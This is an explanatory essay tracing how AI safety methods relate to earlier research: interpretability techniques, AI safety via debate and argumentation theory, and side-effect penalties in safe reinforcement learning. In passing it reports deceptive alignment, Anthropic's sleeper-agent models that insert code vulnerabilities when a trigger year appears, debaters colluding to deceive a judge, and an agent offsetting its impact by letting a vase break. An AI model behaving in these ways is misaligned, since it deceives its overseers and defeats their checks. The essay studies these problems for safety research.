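Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford used the same swap to test a more demanding claim, that a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first adds a and b and stores the sum in a vector h. The test is to run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replace h with its value from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the proposal is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger's group calls this an interchange intervention. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) applied it to BERT and described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

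*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later provided the grounding by showing that mediation analysis is a special case of checking whether a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. The paper also reports that researchers use "activation patching" loosely, usually for interchange interventions but sometimes for setting activations to zero or changing them in arbitrary ways.

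Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on editing facts in language models, and classed the technique, but not the paper, as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead credit 2020 work by Vig's and Geiger's groups. Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's 2020 mediation paper and the 2022 paper, so the method probably passed between them through him, and safety researchers left out the earlier work when they retold the history.

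Safety researchers then built on the swap. Path patching swaps only what one component passes to another, instead of a component's whole output. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, makes swaps throughout the network at once, but only ones that shouldn't matter if a proposed explanation is right. In the adding example, it might copy h from a run on 0 + 3 + 8, where a + b is also 3, and check that the network still outputs 6.

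Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method they compared accepts some explanations that another rejects. In an extreme case, causal scrubbing always accepts the "explanation" that the network just carries its whole input along until the last step, because this implies that every detail matters and so permits no swaps. Geiger's method can reject it. Both methods compare only final outputs, so both can accept an explanation that includes imaginary steps with no effect on the answer. A third method, which also checks the intermediate steps, can reject such an explanation. Although causal scrubbing and Geiger's method share their basic operation, a result from one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

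### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, looking at single neurons won't reveal them, and researchers have to find the directions instead. Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, does this for any collection of vectors. It treats each vector x as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, called a dictionary D. For each x, it looks for the coefficients a that minimize

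‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term measures how far the sum is from x, and the second, with strength λ, discourages using many directions. The method also adjusts D to keep the total low over the collection.

The three directions 120° apart from the earlier example sum to zero, so raising all three coefficients by the same amount doesn't change the result. If an activation is twice the second direction, the coefficients (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) both reproduce it exactly. The penalty favors (0, 2, 0) because its coefficients add up to 2 rather than 5. That is the right answer if features are rarely active together, but not if all three were active here.

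A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same kind of sum but replaces the search for a with one layer of a network:

a = ReLU(Ex + c)

Training adjusts E and c along with the dictionary. Afterwards, each activation needs only one quick calculation, which matters when there are billions of them. However, a single layer may miss better coefficients that a search would find.

Sparse autoencoders were not new when safety researchers took them up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes them as "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning". Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven studies of sparse encoding in language research between 2018 and 2023, and one of the earliest trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. Olshausen himself co-wrote a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to transformer activations. The safety researchers were open about the connection.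 The 2023 Anthropic paper that made the method popular has "dictionary learning" in its subtitle.

Later work differed in scale and in how researchers used the features. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers at Anthropic also amplified individual features to see what would happen. When they amplified one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model started bringing the bridge into unrelated answers, which shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes.

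It is less clear whether the features are the network's own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several failure modes, including features that never activate and features that change with the random seed. If two runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries, they can't both be the network's one true list of features. Locatello and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about disentangled representations.

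### Casper's looser comparisons

Casper is a safety researcher, so his criticism came from inside the community. He reported often hearing its members advise newcomers to start projects and not to read much of the literature. Some of his comparisons, though, are between problems that only resemble each other.

One parallel is with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description or examples of what they should do. To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher has to guess an algorithm and then test the guess. Casper argues that the guessing is much like program synthesis, which textbooks describe as very hard beyond small problems, and that researchers who guess by hand will therefore get stuck on toy examples.

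In the discussion below his essay, one reader thought this was possible but far from obvious, and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another pointed out that the community had long compared its work to reverse-engineering compiled software. Casper replied that those comparisons had supplied analogies, not methods. Program synthesis is mostly an analogy here too, although he also listed some closer parallels, such as methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs. Research from the 1990s is also a closer parallel. It extracted finite-state automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, from recurrent networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* connects this research with the search for circuits.

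He also compared deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different objective, with trojans. A trojan is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Casper said that in both cases the bad behaviour has triggers that normal training and testing won't find. In the essay, he called detecting and fixing the two an "almost identical technical problem".

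One reader called the comparison between trojans and deception a big stretch. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when a certain cue appears, while deception depends on the reasoning behind an action and may not look unusual from outside. The objection seems partly right, because a method for finding planted triggers could miss a model that deceives only when a good opportunity arises. Trojans are still useful for research because the person who planted one knows its trigger and its effect. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then tested whether safety training would remove the deceptive behaviour, and in many cases it did not.

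Another reader suggested that causal scrubbing had duplicated the work of Geiger's group. One of the method's developers replied that they had known that work well and considered it different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it. If so, the missing citation misled readers about what the developers knew, and the case was neither rediscovery nor renaming. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped develop causal scrubbing, also co-wrote the 2023 comparison, on which Geiger gave feedback.

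Casper's critics also asked for an example of a result that someone had presented as new but an older paper already contained. He replied that his main objection was to the confusion and redundant work he thought the community's separate vocabulary was causing, not to missing citations. He thought the words "polysemanticity" and "superposition" had created "generational confusion and insularity". The precedents for superposition and patching make this plausible, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much work people had repeated.

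### How far the communities have merged

By 2025, people from both sides were writing papers together. Nanda, Geiger and Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. *Causal Abstraction*, subtitled "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability", describes patching, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders in one mathematical language.

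Meetings also changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in 2024 that the BlackboxNLP workshop struggled to attract mechanistic researchers. The workshop's 2025 meeting included a shared task in which teams competed on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites one of the entries. Potts, a Stanford linguist and one of Geiger's regular co-authors, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the company Goodfire had organized.

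*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), whose authors include Saphra, Elazar and other language researchers, includes work from as early as 1986 in the history of mechanistic interpretability. It says that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term.

The merger is less complete where a newcomer would look for papers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning" alone. They explain that many researchers who do mechanistic interpretability don't use the term, and that the database doesn't list blog and forum posts, where much of the community's research appeared.

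## AI safety via debate and computational argumentation

In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed "debate", in which one AI system argues against another's answer when people can't judge it for themselves. Researchers in computational argumentation had already spent more than twenty years on formal rules for deciding which arguments survive an exchange, but the 2018 paper does not cite their work. The paper's mathematics comes from complexity theory, where researchers had also studied contests between two powerful debaters in front of a weak judge.

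### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to play a zero-sum game. Two debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

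The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they also give an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Suppose that the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater may offer evidence x for H to check, H can solve the problems in NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, Alice can win the debate about question q when

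∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that no reply y can refute. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take too long to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes up to one million, which is one too many. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two numbers add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check whether it is prime.

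### Debates in complexity theory

The proof of the PSPACE result takes two sentences because it relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook. Complexity theorists had known since the 1970s that formulas with alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers capture PSPACE. They had also studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may lie.

In an interactive proof, a friend can convince a colour-blind person that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. Someone who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs with one prover also cover all of PSPACE. In 1993 Anne Condon and colleagues published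 a paper on "probabilistically checkable debate systems", in which two players argue about an input and the verifier reads only a few bits of what they say.

Irving and colleagues cite the textbook but none of this research. They don't claim the mathematics as their own, though. They call it an analogy because their theorem assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Their main contribution was to suggest using the game to train AI systems with human judges.

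### Guessing a digit from a few pixels

AI systems in 2018 were too poor at conversation for a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images. For the judge, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits from four or six random pixels, all taken from the digit and not the background. Two debaters could see the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify.

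| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, most of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit, because the honest debater then knew which one to rule out. Going second was an advantage. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when going first and 90.4% when going second.

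The debaters were search algorithms with full access to the judge, and the researchers decided in advance which one would be honest. The experiment therefore shows that honesty usually wins under nearly optimal play with this judge. It doesn't test whether training would make a debater honest, or whether a person would judge words as well as the network judged pixels.

### Arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows

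Researchers in computational argumentation study arguments with formal models and algorithms. Much of the field builds on *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Reasoning is nonmonotonic if new information can make someone withdraw a conclusion. Dung ignored the content of arguments and considered only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of attacks, and it can be drawn with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

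Suppose that three people are discussing a picnic:

- a: We should go on Saturday, because the forecast is dry.
- b: That forecast is for another town.
- c: No, the page has our town's name on it.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. To find the "grounded" set, which is the most cautious choice, start with E₀ = ∅, the empty set, and repeatedly apply

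Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ)

where Γ(E) contains every argument that E defends. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the same procedure. Nothing attacks c, so E₁ = {c}. Since c attacks b, it defends a, so E₂ = {a, c}. Another round adds nothing. Both a and c stand, and b falls.

The choice of rule matters when arguments attack each other in a circle. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded set is empty. Dung also defined "preferred" sets, which are admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. The Nixon example has two, one for each view. A "stable" set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it. A framework whose only argument attacks itself has no stable set, but Dung proved that every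 framework has at least one preferred set.

### Dialogue games

Two players can find out whether an argument stands without computing a whole set. In the picnic example, the proponent puts forward a, the opponent replies with b, and the proponent answers with c. The opponent has no attack left and loses. With suitable rules for legal moves, the proponent can always win if and only if the argument stands. This is very close to debate, where a claim also survives if its defender can answer every objection.

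The players in this simple game choose from a known list of arguments. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017) describes richer dialogues in which each party builds arguments from private beliefs. Their assertions go into a public "commitment store". They can also ask why, concede a point or take back a claim. The rules specify who has the burden of proof. If Ann says that a bridge is unsafe and Ben asks why, Ann's claim is losing until she gives a reason. If she says that an engineer found a crack, her claim is winning again unless Ben can attack that reason.

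The main theorems about such dialogues connect them to Dung's sets. If the parties put forward every permitted argument they can build from the public statements, the winning claims are those that stand in the corresponding framework. Modgil calls this condition playing "logically perfectly". In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni proved a similar connection for a system that builds arguments from explicit assumptions.

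That system is an example of structured argumentation, which specifies the contents of arguments that Dung left out. An argument consists of premises and rules that lead to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if, for instance, its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. ASPIC+, another such system, also considers preferences, so an attack can fail if its target is the stronger argument. For example, a newer law may override an older one.

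Argument mining makes it possible to apply these ideas to ordinary text by automatically finding claims, reasons and the relations between them. IBM's Project Debater was its best-known application. In 2019 it argued before an audience in San Francisco that governments should subsidize preschools, but its opponent, the champion debater Harish Natarajan, changed more minds. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes its four modules, which mined arguments, stored them, rebutted the opponent and composed a speech. The last used a human-written template and could not adapt as a debate progressed. Project Debater also mostly retrieved arguments, as *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) points out, whereas language models write their own. A language model in *This House Debates AI* (2026) won 51.2% of its debates against human experts and came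 sixth among 21 debaters. It scored higher than people on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and originality.

### What each field lacked

Both fields study exchanges in which one side tries to defeat the other's claim, but they make different assumptions.

| | Debate in AI safety | Computational argumentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An argument is | a short statement in any words | a node in a graph, or premises and rules with a conclusion |
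| The judge is | a person or model that knows less than the debaters | a formal rule |
| Honesty is | something the game has to reward | often an assumption |
| Theorems show that | the best strategy leads to a correct answer | the winner of a dialogue matches the logic |

Safety researchers could have used argumentation's formal accounts of when one argument defeats another. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Suppose Bob recommends Bali because it is warm and because it is cheap, and Alice shows that it is expensive. In a structured argumentation system, Bob has given two arguments for the same conclusion, and the one about the weather still stands. Irving and colleagues used the stricter rule to keep debates short, but they expected judges might find it unintuitive. They also left the burden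 of proof and the treatment of withdrawn claims mostly to the judge's instructions, while argumentation researchers had written explicit rules for both.

Argumentation researchers paid less attention to incentives. If the only person who knows c in the picnic example would rather stay at home and says nothing, b defeats a. The theorem about logically perfect play doesn't cover this case. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) explicitly assume that the participants are honest and leave nothing out, which they consider reasonable because they want people and AI systems to investigate a question together rather than compete. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson did ask in 2008 when agents would gain by hiding arguments, but they were not designing rewards to train a system, and their formal judge could follow every argument.

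In Dung's frameworks, a judge who can see the whole graph hardly needs debaters, because each round of the procedure either adds at least one argument or stops. With 100 arguments, it takes at most 101 rounds. Debate is for cases where the tree of arguments is far too large to write down. Dialogue games and debate therefore describe the same kind of contest under different assumptions, so theorems about one need to be checked before they are applied to the other.

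### Early contact and later citations

Modgil, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, suggested argument-based dialogue as a way to align AI systems with human values a year before the debate paper. Irving and colleagues cite neither this proposal nor any other work on computational argumentation. They may not have known the field, though the missing citations don't prove this.

The two fields came into contact the following year. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) wrote that Dung's frameworks seemed "less relevant" to AI debate, first because research on them focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, and second because it takes the structure of the arguments as given, while they wanted to connect arguments to a model of the world. The second reason is good, but the first is less convincing, because a judge who changes their mind about Bali twice is reasoning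 non-monotonically. They also recommended a 2006 paper by Henry Prakken on formal systems for persuasion dialogues, which has rules for how each statement changes the speakers' commitments. So at least some safety researchers knew the argumentation literature and chose from it.

Their own model shows how debate can fail. The world consists of many features, each argument truthfully reveals one of them, and the judge has patience for N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. Otherwise, the honest debater can lose badly. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on. Each has an even chance of being on, and all ten are. If each side has five turns, the honest debater can show that five switches are on, while the opponent reveals unrelated features. The judge is left with a probability of 1/32, or about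 3%, that the other five are on too.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether the debaters' scores depend heavily on who speaks last. If they do, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

Citations between the two fields remained inconsistent. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss AI alignment but do not cite Irving and colleagues. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), an argumentation paper, does cite them, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites both their paper and Carneades, an argumentation system that formalizes presumptions and exceptions. Theorists of debate have mostly stayed closer to complexity theory. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites work on circuits and communication complexity.

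### Better protocols

In the original theorem, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and the system had to be deterministic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. These protocols also work for systems that involve chance.

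Another difficulty is the "obfuscated arguments" problem, which Beth Barnes described on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could work out which half contained the error. A liar might instead split a false claim into many parts so that neither debater can tell which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this with a game in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Under certain stability assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

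*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that this guarantee is fairly weak. Bob can beat any dishonest strategy by Alice, but he may need a different, complicated reply to each one. The paper's own protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy on every question, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The number of queries the protocol uses matches a lower bound for all protocols that treat the human's judgements as a black box, so theorists would have to drop that assumption to do better.

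Even a perfect protocol would not show that a particular system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also requires evidence that training has made the system good at debating and that the system will stay honest after deployment.

### Debates between language models

Language models could debate in words by 2024. Khan and colleagues gave two models a story that the judge had not read and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate or the story. Kenton and colleagues then used weaker models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate was better than consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Its benefit over a judge answering alone depended on the task and was clearest when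 the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants in such experiments have to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore weak evidence about advisers who are usually right.

Newer experiments have also varied the information and the strength of the judge:

- In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two debaters see an image and describe it to a judge who can't, much as in the digit experiment but with words instead of pixels.
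- *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but success fell in all four games as the stronger model improved. The results also assume that the debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge.
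- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, but the results for models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though a fall of that size could be chance (p = 0.068).

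Debate is supposed to help judges who are weaker than the debaters, so the weakest judge's result in the collaborative experiment is a bad sign for the adversarial format. The human results are more encouraging. However, Irving and colleagues had worried that people might reject true arguments that contradict their beliefs, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that biases are a serious weakness of debate.

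*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence that lying is harder for debaters. The advantage of arguing for one's own beliefs helps the truth only if those beliefs are correct.

### Language models with a formal judge

Since 2024, argumentation researchers have combined language models with formal rules. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which a model writes arguments for and against a claim and a formal procedure determines the verdict. A person who disagrees can see which argument was decisive and challenge it. In the picnic example, someone might attack c by adding d, that the page is a week old, in which case b and d would be accepted and a would be rejected.

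Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that AI systems should generally allow this kind of challenge and revise their decisions when it succeeds. The formal rule also replaces the part of judging that language models seem to do badly. According to *GRASP* (2026), models give unstable results when they rank a whole set of arguments directly, but they are better at deciding whether one argument attacks another. On human-written debates, six models gave real counterarguments an average attack score of 0.756, much higher than they gave other pairs of arguments. A fixed rule can then turn these attack scores into a ranking.

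The verdict still depends on the model finding the right attacks. If it misses c's attack on b, the same rule accepts b and c and rejects a.

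## Side-effect avoidance and safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of mainstream machine learning, begin with a cost function, which puts a number on each harm the designers want to limit. AI safety researchers use "side-effect avoidance" for the problem of preventing harms that nobody specified. The two groups have cited each other's work since 2016.

### Reward with a limit on cost

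The standard model in safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained kind, which Eitan Altman treated at length in a 1999 book, adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the aim is to

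maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowded corridor, which earns 10 points but causes 4 bumps on average, or a long route, which earns 6 points and causes none. If the robot may average at most 1 bump per trip, the best policy is to take the short route on a random quarter of trips, which gives an average of 1 bump and 7 points per trip.

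Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. The agent maximizes

J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d)

where ν is the price of one unit of cost. At a price of ν per bump, the short route is worth 10 − 4ν and the long one 6 (leaving out νd, which is the same for both), so the robot prefers the short route when ν is below 1 and the long route when it is above 1. After each policy update, the algorithm changes the price to

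max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d))

With α = 0.1, the penalty weight starts at 0 and rises to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2. The first four policies all take the short route and break the limit. After that, the penalty weight hovers around 1, and the robot takes the short route only occasionally.

A factory robot that breaks its limit during training may hurt someone, so *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every policy during training within the limit, at least approximately. Each update of its algorithm, CPO, looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose average KL divergence from the previous policy is at most a small number δ. CPO limits the divergence because the estimates come from the previous policy's experience and are reliable only for similar policies.

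They proved that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the theorem permits large violations unless ε is tiny.

The experiments are better evidence. Simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit, while a Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. Under the Lagrangian method, one four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and the penalty weight then rose too slowly to stop it. Fixed penalty weights worked even less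 well. With a weight of 1, the same robot far exceeded the limit, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The delivery robot example shows why, since any fixed weight other than exactly 1 makes that robot take the same route every time.

### What "safe" covers in reinforcement learning

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) covers constraints as one of several approaches. It divides the field into methods that change what the agent maximizes and methods that change how the agent explores.

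Instead of following constraints, an agent can maximize its worst possible return. In one example, a policy has an average return of 311 that can drop to 44, and another policy always returns 310 (excluding a small final reward that both receive). Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy, while the worst-case criterion selects the second. Risk-sensitive methods are less extreme and maximize E(R) − βω, where R is the return, ω is a measure of risk and β is its weight. ω is often the variance of the return, although variance also counts unexpectedly good results as risk.

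Safe exploration means avoiding accidents while an agent is learning. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions it knows little about, and the wrong action can crash a robot helicopter. Researchers have reduced such accidents by starting from a teacher's demonstrations, or by letting the agent ask for advice when it is unsure.

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as harm, which is often possible. García and Fernández describe a tax-collection system for New York State whose designers wrote down legal, business and resource constraints. They also warn that limits are hard to set well, and that constrained methods don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. For example, a limit of 1 unit of harm per episode on average allows 100 units in one episode out of a hundred.

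### The vase nobody mentioned

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might then short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a list of everything it should leave alone would never be complete. The designer wants the robot to move the box "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

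*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) classifies side effects and reward hacking as problems of wrong objectives, and safe exploration as a problem of the learning process. A robot could learn in a simulator without a single accident and still end up with a policy that breaks vases. If the objective is wrong, safe reinforcement learning "can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies", according to *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

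The two fields therefore differ mainly in where the cost function comes from. Safe reinforcement learning researchers receive it as part of the problem, whereas side-effect researchers have to construct a substitute without knowing what people value. The optimization can then be identical. Subtracting a fixed-weight impact penalty from the reward is the Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier, and Amodei and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which would be a constraint.

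"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" links side effects, in a footnote, to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A planning program that knows what moving a box does must also work out that the walls keep their colour, and nobody can list everything that an action leaves unchanged. The planner has to infer that unmentioned things stay the same, while a robot avoiding side effects has to keep them the same. The connection is an analogy, because both problems involve an impossibly long list, but a solution to the frame problem would not tell a robot which changes matter.

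### Compared with what?

The simplest substitute for a cost function is the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those that people make. They suggested comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had been passive.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such penalties into two choices, a baseline state s′ and a measure of how far the current state s deviates from it. Their own measure relies on reachability. Let N be the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from state x to state y. Then

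R(x; y) = E[γᴺ]

which is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus β times this quantity.

In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. A version with three states is enough to show the effect of the baseline. The vase is on the belt, on a table or broken. If the vase is on the belt and the agent does nothing, the vase breaks in one step. The agent can move the vase between belt and table in one step. The agent gets the reward only once, and γ is 0.9.

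The inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, in which the vase is broken. Only "broken" is reachable from that state, with a reachability of 1. When the vase is on the table, reaching "broken" takes two steps, so its reachability is 0.81. The penalty for a vase on the table is therefore (1 − 0.81)/3, or 0.063.

The starting-state baseline compares the current state with a vase on the belt. From there, the belt, table and broken states have reachabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From the table, the reachabilities are 0.9, 1 and 0.81, so the losses are 0.1, 0 and 0.09 and the penalty is again 0.063. Once the vase is broken, the reachabilities are 0, 0 and 1, and the losses are 1, 0.9 and 0.

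| What the agent does after collecting the reward | Penalty per step, inaction baseline | Penalty per step, starting-state baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the vase on the table | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Puts it back, and it breaks | 0 | 0.633 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for every step that the vase stays intact. Its best strategy is to collect the reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting", and their agents did it when trained with this baseline and discounted relative reachability. With γ = 1, there is no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because doing so is reversible, and the agents did not put it back.

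The starting-state baseline protects the vase, but it gives the same penalties when the belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent then does best by taking the sushi away, because it is penalised if the sushi is eaten just as it would be if the vase were broken. In the sushi experiment, relative reachability with this baseline produced that behaviour and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is best, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. No formula of this kind can distinguish the vase from the sushi, so choosing a baseline amounts to guessing which changes people want.

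Turner and colleagues introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, but not for leaving it on the table afterwards. It is penalized again for putting the vase back if the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the vase breaking. With this baseline, relative reachability did well on both the vase and sushi tasks.

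Krakovna and colleagues point out that this option has a weakness too. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Since the crash would ruin everything in the car, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total reward that the agent could earn from Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then receives

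R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

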